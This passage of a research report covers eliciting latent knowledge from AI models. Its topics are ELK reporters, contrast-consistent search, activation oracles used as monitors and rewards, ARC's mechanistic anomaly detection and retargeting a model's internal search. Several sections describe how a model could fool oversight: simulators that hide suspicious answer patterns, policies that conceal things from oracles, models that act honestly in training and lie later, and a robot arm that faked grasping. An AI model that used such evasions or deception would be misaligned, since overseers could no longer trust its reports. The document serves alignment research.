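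This fails against a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and steals the real one only if he is sure that nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed the first step, it can establish that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will steal it. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe so. The two always go together in training, so the shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy there, but it gives the wrong answer if this robber steals the diamond. Because a predictor may also work out early what people will believe, an early place in the computation isn't enough to single out the state of the diamond.

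Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. The translator depends on the details of one predictor's variables, while the simulator needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies. A simulator can avoid the penalty by checking a few internal variables before it answers and producing nonsense if they don't have the expected values. It then depends on the predictor's internals without using what they represent.

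The last main proposal compares a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose that when a plan reads one memory location repeatedly, there is a 49 per cent chance that it corrupts the camera and a 1 per cent chance that it stops the thief. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People don't know about the memory trick, so they give each outcome a 1 per cent chance. When they see a safe diamond, they find tampering and a real defence equally likely, and either alone would explain the footage. Over many such plans, the human simulator therefore reports tampering about 25 per cent of the time and a real defence about 25 per cent of the time, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. The translator reports tampering 49 per cent of the time and a real defence 1 per cent of the time, and its answers don't show this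 pattern.

This applies conceptual-role semantics to the reporter's answers, because it tests whether they fit together as statements about one world should. A simulator could pass by learning which patterns look suspicious and adjusting its answers to hide them. It would have to find out where people's expectations are wrong, but a model of the world only slightly better than theirs might be enough for that, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to read a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive.

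The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another proposal, to reward reporters whose answers vary more. When the footage looks normal, the human simulator always answers "yes", while the translator's answer depends on what is really happening. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find compatible with the footage. Its answers vary, but they don't depend on what really happened to the diamond.

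These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but not how often it would. For real systems, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A single direct translator would then be enough to stop a bad plan. If the reporters were used to reward a planner, the reward would be their lowest score, so the planner would have to find a situation that misleads all of them at once. That is harder than misleading one reporter, but quite possible if most of them are simulating the same people. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, an idea related to the anomaly detection covered in the next section.

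### Contrast-consistent search

A year later, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid human labels altogether. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers took a yes-or-no question and made two versions of it, one ending in "yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "no" (x⁻). They ran both through a language model and adjusted the activations so that a probe couldn't simply detect which word came last. They then fitted a probe p, with no information about the right answers, to minimise the average of

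(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

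The method identifies truth by a functional role, or a small piece of one. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and the probe looks for whatever behaves that way. But very many features do. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as mentioning a horse. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). A linear probe can find such a feature only if the activations encode the right combination of h and the final word along one direction. The proof doesn't guarantee this, but their experiments showed that it does happen. When they added to each prompt the opinion of a character called Alice about a film review, the method often found a probe for Alice's opinion instead of one for whether the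 review was positive. The method had therefore found a small human simulator without using any human labels.

Even a perfect truth probe would have the same loss if its scores were reversed, so researchers need outside information to know which end of the scale means "true".

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already criticised the method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). In their tests, probes fitted to labelled true and false sentences failed on simple negations of such sentences, and contrast-consistent probes could reach a low loss while classifying badly. They also observed that common belief is consistent under negation in much the same way as truth. A method that relies on this consistency can't make the distinction between truth and common belief that the diamond example requires.

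### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards that an internal state should meet before researchers call it a belief. The state should be accurate, meaning it is usually right about things the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, meaning its values for related statements fit together logically and as probabilities, which requires much more than consistency under negation. It should be uniform, meaning one way of reading it works across subjects and not just on a single topic such as capital cities. And the model should use it, so that changing the state changes what the model does in a way that makes sense for that belief.

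In this report's terms, accuracy is a correlational condition and use is a functional-role condition. Coherence also concerns role, namely how the state relates to other states. Uniformity guards against a state that correlates with truth on only one kind of material. None of the four conditions concerns the state's history.

These standards would have ruled out a probe for mentions of horses, but they don't clearly separate truth from human opinion. A state that tracks what an informed person would say is accurate wherever informed people are right. It is also fairly coherent, since informed people mostly are, and it can be uniform across subjects. A language model that learned from human text will use it. The standards still help in the diamond example, where the predictor relies on the diamond's real location to predict events such as when a screen will tear. Researchers could change the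 candidate state and see which predictions are affected. The state probably concerns the diamond if the predicted position of the robber's bag changes, and people's beliefs if only predictions of what they will say change. Researchers could only run this test on cases they understand, so they would again be relying on generalisation for the others.

### Activation oracles

Recent work has produced reporters that people can actually use. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. The researchers take an activation vector v from the target model and add it to the oracle's own activations h at a placeholder in the question, early in the oracle's processing:

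h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The added vector has v's direction and h's length, so one oracle can read activations of very different sizes.

They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about hidden instructions that the target model received, such as an order to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets, including "Is this statement true?" In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came before or after the ones whose activations it receives. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end processor.

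It is hard to tell whether an oracle reports what the model represents or merely reconstructs the text. Like a powerful probe, an oracle can work out the answer itself, by recovering the text from the activations and then answering as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion, and it is the human simulator's strategy applied to text instead of footage. Parts of the oracles' training encourage it, since predicting the preceding words is text inversion, and a well-informed reader could supply the labels for "Is this statement true?"

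Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on facts that appear nowhere in the text. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. They also trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only the words "My name is" and a name. When asked about that person's favourite food, sport and so on, the oracles for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. None of the oracles had been trained on activations from a model altered in this way.

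These results show that the oracles do more than invert text, though not reliably. Some of the errors may come from the models being read rather than from the oracles. Chalmers distinguishes beliefs that are active at the moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would store in its weights. A model may have stored Maria Silva's favourite food without activating that fact when it reads her name, in which case an oracle couldn't find it in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also suspect that their models didn't encode the biographies robustly, since the models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about them correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts were tested with yes-or-no questions.

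Unlike in the diamond problem, the researchers in these tests knew every secret because somebody had planted it. They could therefore score answers that no reader of the text could have worked out, which Christiano and colleagues could not assume was possible. But the tests show only that an oracle can report facts people already have words for, and the vault's planner might rely on something about transistors that nobody has discovered.

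In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had another language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score on their new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The answers also became less vague, but they still often include made-up details.

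A developer who wanted a reward from an oracle would do better to use the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" than the answer itself. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no", but the gap separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that the confidence an oracle states in words gives almost no information about whether its answer is right.

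Agreement between repeated answers is a better guide. When Bauer and colleagues asked for a secret word ten times and kept only answers that appeared at least eight times, accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but four items in five were discarded. This method filters out guesses, which vary from one attempt to the next, but it would not filter out a human simulator, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

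### Oracles as monitors and as rewards

So far researchers have mainly used oracles to inspect models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers tried the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes asking oversight questions about transcripts to a newer oracle, which reads activations from every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters. The old ambiguity persists in the question about evaluation. If a prompt looks like a test, an oracle that reports the model's belief and one that reports the impression of any sensible reader will both answer "evaluation". Their answers differ only when the model has noticed something a reader would miss, or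 has missed something a reader would notice.

No published experiment seems to use an oracle's answers as a plain reward. Alexander Pan and colleagues came closest in 2024 with LatentQA, the forerunner of these oracles. They treated their decoder's answers as a differentiable loss and used it to control models, for example to change the sentiment of the models' text. This method passes the training signal through the decoder into the activations. Passing the signal through the original probe in this way degraded that probe in Fel and colleagues' experiments. An oracle may be easier to mislead this way than a linear probe, because it is a whole language model and small changes to its input can have complicated effects.

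Suppose instead that a developer runs the policy's text through a frozen copy of the target model and rewards the policy when an oracle outputs "no" to "Is the writer hiding something?" If the oracle works largely by text inversion, the policy can earn the reward by writing text that seems candid to a reader. Early in training, the easiest way may be to become more candid. Later, the highest rewards will go to text that conceals something no reader would suspect, which is the third row of the table for the diamond.

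Another problem is that a frozen copy processes only the text it receives, so its activations may not contain a secret the policy has learned since the copying or a decision the policy doesn't write down. The oracle could instead read the live policy's activations, but training could then change them in ways the oracle might not interpret correctly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes another way to get a false "no". It distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can report, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle with a blind spot for deception would give every deceptive answer the full reward.

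Developers could test for these failures by giving the policy a secret before training. While rewarding the policy through the oracle, they would periodically question the oracle about the secret and put the same questions to an ordinary language model that sees only the policy's text. If the oracle draws on the policy's knowledge at the start, it should answer more accurately than the text-only model and keep that advantage throughout training. If the advantage shrinks while the reward keeps rising, training has moved the policy towards text on which the oracle reports no more than the text-only model could guess.

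## Trusting a readout only when it fires for its usual reason

A reporter that simulates a person and one that translates the predictor's knowledge give the same answers wherever people can check them. A year after describing this problem, ARC proposed judging a favourable reading by what produced it. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), ARC's Paul Christiano suggests explaining why the diamond appears on camera when it is known to be in the vault. When the diamond appears in a new case, developers check whether the same explanation applies, and give the reading no credit if the explanation doesn't.

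The proposal is meant for rewards as well as monitoring. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's research, gives the example of a robot arm that people tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. It would have received no reward for this if rewards had been limited to pictures that arose in the usual way.

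### From trusted cases to a refusal

Developers start with a dataset of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and does stay there. In these cases, the predictor's output follows a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it hardly changes over time. One explanation is that training made the predictor match reality, and real diamonds stay put. Christiano calls this explanation "teleological" and sets it aside, because the finished weights determine what the predictor does, whatever process produced them. He wants a "mechanistic" explanation of how these weights, run on these inputs, produce the pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

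Suppose a robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted image stays the same, but the atoms behind it change, so the explanation no longer applies. It also fails if the robber makes the cameras show a recording, because the light no longer comes from the diamond. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. The atoms normally keep their arrangement because they resist small disturbances, but here the robber engineered an enormous disturbance to restore it.

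f(x) is a number that the model computes from an input x, such as how likely the diamond is to appear safe. On the trusted dataset, f varies around its mean E[f], and the explanation accounts for this variation. For a new input x*, developers ask how much of f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for. This method looks for inputs that the model processes in a strange way, even if they look ordinary, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves strange.

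A real model would probably rely on many mechanisms, and a few cases of tampering might have slipped into the trusted data. Christiano therefore suggests choosing a small ε that is larger than the share of favourable readings with a bad cause. A set of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the favourable readings in the trusted data. A new reading gets credit only to the extent that every plausibly good set explains it. The following invented figures show the effect when ε is 0.1 per cent.

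| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases | Credit for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 80.00% | Full |
| The doors stop a thief | 19.91% | Full |
| A net catches a thief | 0.04% | None |
| Someone has tampered with the cameras | 0.05% | None |

A set that omits the doors explains only 80.09 per cent of the trusted cases, so every plausibly good set includes them. Tampering gets no credit, because a set can omit it and still explain 99.95 per cent. Nobody has to identify tampering as the bad mechanism for this to work. The net is harmless, but it also gets no credit because it is rare. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable. If developers cleaned the data until tampering made up 0.01 per cent of it, they could lower ε to 0.02 per cent and the net would get credit.

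Setting ε too low is more dangerous. If unnoticed tampering made up 0.2 per cent of the trusted cases, a set without it would explain only 99.8 per cent. Every plausibly good set would then have to include tampering, and later tampered pictures would get full credit.

### Millikan's Normal explanation

Ruth Millikan's historical theory also has to separate successes that fix a state's content from lucky ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her term "Normal way" refers to how a representation's consumers did their job on the occasions that helped preserve those consumers. The capital N marks an ideal, not an average. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan observes that the average little fish gets eaten by a bigger one, but this doesn't make being eaten biologically normal.

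Millikan's main example in *A Bet With Peacocke* is the honeybee's dance, whose form varies with the location of nectar and directs other bees to it. Suppose a dance directs bees to a spot with no nectar, but a strong wind blows them to some elsewhere, or the owner of a bee trap at the spot carries them to a good source. In both cases the bees get nectar, but the dance was wrong. Its content depends on a single explanation that covers most past successes, in which there was nectar where the dance indicated. Even if a lucky wind led a few ancestors to nectar, the content wouldn't become "nectar here, or a helpful wind". Millikan therefore answers the disjunction problem by excluding successes that the shared explanation doesn't cover.

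Christiano's post doesn't mention Millikan, and the comparison is this report's own. Both Christiano and Millikan start from cases that went well, look for the explanation those cases share, and exclude successes that have a different explanation. Christiano's proposal is therefore the closest of those considered here to the historical account.

Unlike Millikan's theory, ARC's proposal does not depend on selection. For Millikan, the cases that matter are those that helped preserve the mechanism, whether or not anyone knows about them. In ARC's proposal, developers choose the cases, which need not have played any part in training, so two developers with the same model but different trusted datasets could arrive at different normal reasons. ARC's check would also give the same verdicts for the model and for a file of random numbers that happened to match its weights, though on Millikan's theory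 the file's states would have no content. The check concerns the role a mechanism plays now and uses past cases only to decide which role is the right one.

A reading can fail ARC's check and still be true. Suppose someone makes the cameras show a recording of the diamond while the real diamond sits untouched in the vault. "The diamond is there" is true, and on Millikan's theory a representation with that content would be correct, if only by luck. The reading would still fail ARC's check, because the usual grounds for trusting it are missing.

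### Choosing which cases to trust

A trusted dataset without tampering can't separate "the diamond is there" from "the diamond is there or the cameras have been tampered with". The good conditions in some correlational theories have the same limitation. ARC's proposal improves on correlation because the diamond and tampering can produce the same reading by different routes through the model, so explaining how the model produced a reading can distinguish them.

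Someone still has to confirm that the diamond was really there. Developers could inspect the vault in person, or use records from before any system involved could tamper. Theorists who hold that recent selection determines a part's function would look to the latest cases. Earlier cases are usually safer, because a policy that has since been rewarded for good pictures is more likely to have found ways to fake them. But older data resembles fewer of today's situations, so the check will reject harmless things more often.

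### New defences and a second sensor

Suppose the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, and the AI later stops a robber with a clever new defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason as new as tampering would be, so the check may reject both. Christiano considers this a more serious problem than false alarms caused by rare mechanisms. A commenter on his post suggested that in important cases we typically want a system to act for unusual reasons.

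Millikan allows for novelty by describing functions in terms of relations. A photocopier still works normally when it prints a pattern that no copier has printed before, because its function is to match whatever is in the feeder. A new defence would likewise count as normal if the usual reason were "the AI stopped whatever threatened the diamond". Developers would need a principled way to choose that description, since one that is too broad would also count tampering as normal.

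Christiano's remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether no robber comes or a defence stops one, both readings are good because the diamond is safe. If a robber tampers with each sensor, the readings can still both be good, but the diamond's safety isn't their common cause. The check would therefore test whether the sensors agree because of their usual common cause, while allowing new explanations of why the diamond is safe.

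This remedy requires trusted data that include some visible thefts. If both sensors give a good reading exactly when the diamond is safe, and it is safe in a share p of the trusted cases, the covariance between the readings is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 when p is 0.9 but zero when p is 1, so data without any thefts contain no covariance to explain. The method also has to exclude a robber's decision to tamper with both sensors, because that is a common cause of the readings too. Christiano thought the method might work for simple kinds of explanation, but put it aside until ARC had a better account of what an explanation is.

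### Explanations that cover guarding and tampering alike

An explanation can also be too broad. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi gives the example of explaining that the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI has the goal of making them show one. This explanation fits equally well whether the AI honestly guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Yet explanations can't always avoid goals. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because its employees are fairly competent and stocking the shelves is their job, though he doesn't know how they do it. He never found a clear rule for how much an explanation may rely on goals and competence in this way.

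Deceptive models raise the same difficulty. A model might answer honestly in training because this helps it gain power later, then lie once lying helps more. *ARC's research agenda*, a critical essay, objects that such a model acts for its usual reason throughout, so a detector would find nothing unusual. Christiano hopes that a finer explanation would reveal the change. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Later, the answers vary with its strategy. Both descriptions can be true, so whether the model counts as acting for its usual reason depends on how finely the explanation divides its reasoning.

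Critics of Millikan worried that her theory's explanations include too much detail. A frog benefits from catching a fly only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is nearby, so the theory might seem to include both conditions in the content of the frog's state. Millikan replied that a state can represent a condition only if the system that produces the state can track that condition, and a frog's eye can't track infection. Her reply removes the unwanted detail, but it doesn't help much with the vault. A capable predictor tracks both the diamond and its image, so either could belong in the explanation.

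Matolcsi also feared that ARC would have to accept some regularities in a model's behavior without explanation. If a chess model's estimate that a queen is worth nine pawns needs no explanation, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" does. In a 2026 reply to his post, an ARC member wrote that the group now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to take only facts about the outside world as given. That would rule out "it just behaves well" as an explanation. But even a complete explanation of the computation has to be divided into mechanisms before the ε rule can leave any of them out. If guarding and tampering are grouped together in that division, both would still get full credit.

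### When training changes the mechanism

The explanation describes one set of weights. If the predictor is a frozen reader, the explanation stays accurate however the policy changes, although the policy may bring about situations the explanation doesn't cover. If developers keep training the predictor, its mechanism can change. Christiano describes a simple predictor that assumes objects persist and a complex one in which persistence follows from the physics of light and atoms. If training turned the simple predictor into the complex one, the old explanation would no longer apply to any reading, and the check would reject even legitimate readings.

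The developers could explain the new predictor on the original trusted cases. If they also added recent cases, they might include some in which the policy had tampered. In the example above, tampering would only have to rise from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent of the data to exceed ε and become one of the normal reasons.

ARC now hopes to build explanations while a model trains. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of its researchers, describes recording each new structure as it enters the weights. The reason comes from cryptography, where most researchers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless, but a record of the training might still reveal how it works. We would then need the model's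 history as evidence about its present mechanism, even though that history plays no part in defining the normal reason.

### Tests on language models

Christiano proposed several tests that researchers could run without a full theory of explanation. In one, they would train a model to behave normally on clean data but give very large outputs on inputs containing a hidden trigger. A detector with access to the clean data would have to recognise when the trigger caused a large output.

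EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has tested detectors on "quirky" language models, which researchers fine-tune to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compares many detectors that learn what a model's internal features look like in trusted contexts and flag test cases that differ substantially. Some detectors distinguished normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none did on every task. The paper concludes that these methods may suit low-stakes uses but need further advances before high-stakes ones.

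EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that, outside arithmetic, detection worked much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B v0.1, which the group had trained in the same way. Llama still showed the intended quirks, though somewhat less strongly. The distance between the average activations in Alice's and Bob's contexts largely explained how well detection worked, and this distance was smaller in Llama.

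A calculation shows why distance matters so much. Suppose the trusted activations form a round cloud in n dimensions, and the anomalous ones form an identical cloud whose centre lies δ standard deviations away. A detector that measures only how far a point is from the trusted centre has an AUC of roughly

Φ(δ² / √(4n + 4δ²)).

With n = 100 and δ = 3, the detector's AUC is 0.67, while a probe fitted to labelled examples of both kinds would reach 0.98. The probe uses only the one direction that matters, but the detector has no advance information about how an anomaly will differ, so it also picks up the noise in the other 99 dimensions. At δ = 5, the detector's AUC rises to 0.87.

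These experiments test only part of ARC's idea, because they measure the distance between activations, which doesn't explain an output. A detector might flag Bob's cases because the prompt contains a different name, even when the model reaches its answer in the usual way. It might also miss a change in mechanism that moves the activations only slightly.

ARC has done little recent work on the check. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as an optional part of the agenda, mostly "on the back burner", and adds that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC's recent posts are about estimating the behaviour of random networks from their weights. Christiano, who returned to lead it in 2026, still believes that explanations will help developers define rewards by the causes of what they observe. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that the main obstacle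 will probably be finding the explanations at all, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

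## Pointing a model's internal search at one of its concepts

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed that developers find the part of a trained model that searches for plans and rewire it to pursue one of the model's own concepts. He calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would use ARC's check to decide which readings to reward, but under Wentworth's strategy they would reward none. As in Byrnes's plan, the optimization pressure would come from the model's own search over plans.

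### Two assumptions and three steps

The strategy works only if the model contains a suitable concept. For this, Wentworth relies on his natural abstraction hypothesis. *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* quotes it as the claim that many kinds of cognitive system will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If so, a model that learns about people should acquire something close to our concept of a person's intentions.

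The proposal also needs the model to contain a retargetable search process, one that accepts any goal from a wide range. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth gives the example of a route planner, which can take any start and end point on a map. Such a process can also call itself. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first use the same method to look for a route to Sacramento.

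Given both assumptions, developers would first identify the internal concept that corresponds to the aim they want, such as "what the user intends", and then identify the search process. Finally, they would set the search's goal to that concept, either by changing the input that specifies the goal or by rewiring the search directly.

Wentworth says retargeting the search removes the inner alignment problem, where a trained model may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. For example, a model trained on mazes where the exit is always green may learn to look for green things. Retargeting would replace whatever goal the model had learned. The outer alignment problem would remain, because developers would still have to choose a goal that captures what people want.

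Wentworth also sees difficulties. The target will probably resemble a sentence in the model's own concepts more than a single concept, which fits the earlier point that a concept alone doesn't specify what should be true of whom. Developers may have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, to keep a misaligned model from emerging first. He wouldn't trust the strategy with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could then be disastrous. The second assumption is easier to avoid than the first because programmers might build the search themselves, as Byrnes pointed out in a comment.

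### Whether search can be separated from its heuristics

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems we care about will contain a retargetable search. He considered the idea that they will a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence for it. He also argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, the shortcuts that suggest promising options. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then generating those plans matters most, and changing how the model chooses among them may not help.

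The benefit of choosing among plans depends on which plans the generator proposes. If the plans' value for the new goal is normally distributed, the best of ten will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million will be 4.9 above it. However, choosing cannot yield a kind of plan that the generator never proposes.

Wentworth replied that search and heuristics are not rivals. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

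g + h,

where g is the distance travelled so far and h is a heuristic's estimate of the distance remaining. A program can create such heuristics automatically by relaxing the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves the straight-line distance, which works for any destination. Wentworth expects trained models to have general ways of generating heuristics, along with some that suit a particular environment but not a particular goal.

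In an invented example, a robot on a large open grid can move one square at a time in four directions. Its planner has always looked for a route to a charger 10 squares to the east, and the developers now want it to reach one 10 squares to the west. If the heuristic calculates the distance to the current goal, A* examines 10 squares before reaching the new charger. With no heuristic, it examines at least 181. If the heuristic is a stored table of distances to the old charger, the planner still finds the shortest route, but it examines at least 371 squares, more than with no heuristic, because the table lists shorter distances for squares to the east.

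Mark Xu argued that powerful systems will depend on shortcuts of this last kind. The chess program Stockfish combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its developers wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would be useless, and the developers would probably have to recompute its tables of endgame positions. Xu therefore expected a retargeted model to lose out to models still pursuing the goals they were trained on. Wentworth agreed that specialised systems can be much faster, but replied that most of the danger comes from generally capable systems, not specialised ones. Another commenter thought that retargeted models could pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough if developers retargeted all the relevant models.

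Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a search with a single fixed goal, and he saw no reason training wouldn't fill it with heuristics for that goal. In the other, the system calls a search subroutine on problems it formulates itself. Wentworth had roughly the second in mind. Shah asked which part of it the developers would retarget, since something in the system must already be choosing a new goal for each call. He also asked why, if they could replace that part with a fixed concept without crippling the system, training hadn't already replaced it with a fixed concept of reward.

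Wentworth answered that developers should retarget only the "outermost call", the one that starts the whole process. A system told to make a town healthier might call its search to find a site for a clinic, and again to find the money. Those inner calls should keep their temporary goals, because solving subproblems is what makes the search useful. Shah agreed that a trained model could have this design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

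They also disagreed about whether anyone could retarget an adult human's search. Shah doubted it, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it possible, because people already take on very different tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. He added that most people seldom use this ability and would behave quite differently if their search had one permanent target.

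Shah also objected on practical grounds that retargeting gains nothing from interpretability tools until they can find both the concept and the search, while other safety methods benefit even from weak tools. In debate, for instance, where two models argue before a judge, one could point to signs that the other was thinking about making pathogens.

### Search and goals inside real networks

Researchers have since found planning inside several networks, including networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used directions found by probes to alter a Sokoban network's internal plan, and the network carried out the altered plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network whose plans faded after 10 to 15 squares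 on a very large level. When the researchers changed its weights to make plans extend further, it solved the level. Neither experiment gave the network a new goal.

Chess offers better evidence about heuristics. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose network can choose a move without external search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that this network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play, but that how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

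In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. In 97 per cent of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The later layers favoured safer play, and most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice. When the researchers reduced the effect of the opponent's threats on the network's play, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. This supports part of Shah's case. Even if developers retargeted a look-ahead process perfectly, tendencies elsewhere in the network could still determine its behaviour.

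A network may also lack a single goal to replace. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes. It pursued several goals depending on context, and 11 of its channels tracked where the cheese was. Changing a single activation could redirect the network. This edit may have retargeted it, or, if the activation marks the cheese's location, may only have given it a false belief about where the cheese was. The network would go to the new place either way.

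*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model moving through a grid encoded a rough map, including its own position and the goal's. When the model reasoned before acting, this information gave way to information about its next action. Developers would therefore have to know when to make the edit as well as where.

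Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) have come closest to demonstrating retargeting, in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model with 32 billion parameters a list of tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier words to later ones, and the researchers located those that carried information about the next task. In one experiment, they gave 250 of these heads the stored activations for a different list while the rest of the model processed the original. The model carried out the next task from the substituted list about 94 per cent of the time, even when the two lists called for different programming languages.

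The model seems to have no lasting goal state that developers could set once. Passing a result from one token to a later one takes a layer, and the current task became readable only after layer 40 of 64. The model could therefore have carried it forward for at most 24 tokens, yet it often stayed on a task for more than 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading its instructions, compares them with the code written so far, and works out what remains. In such a model, developers would have to control what the heads read throughout the task. The goal is also encoded redundantly. Blocking a core set of 122 heads from reading the task barely affected performance, while blocking 250 reduced it sharply.

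### Putting a description where a goal belongs

Wentworth doesn't name a theory of content, but each step relies on one. Developers would probably locate the concept by correlation, using a probe or similar tool. Or they could look for a structural match, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. In an earlier post, *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth observes that a detailed physical model of a forest would contain the trees, but that no one could tell from its predictions alone which parts were trees.

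Structures match so easily that a match can't settle what a model's activations represent unless the model also uses the match in a way that explains its success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes language models whose activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours people perceive. But these activations might instead mirror patterns in how people write about colours, which resemble the relations among the colours themselves. Likewise, a structure that matches human flourishing might only mirror how people write about flourishing.

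Developers must recognise the search by what it does, so finding it depends on functional role. The final edit also depends on functional role, because it takes a state that the model uses to describe the world and puts it where a goal belongs. When a belief doesn't match the world, the system should revise the belief in light of evidence, but when a goal doesn't match the world, the system should change the world. A state that performs one of these roles well may not be able to perform the other.

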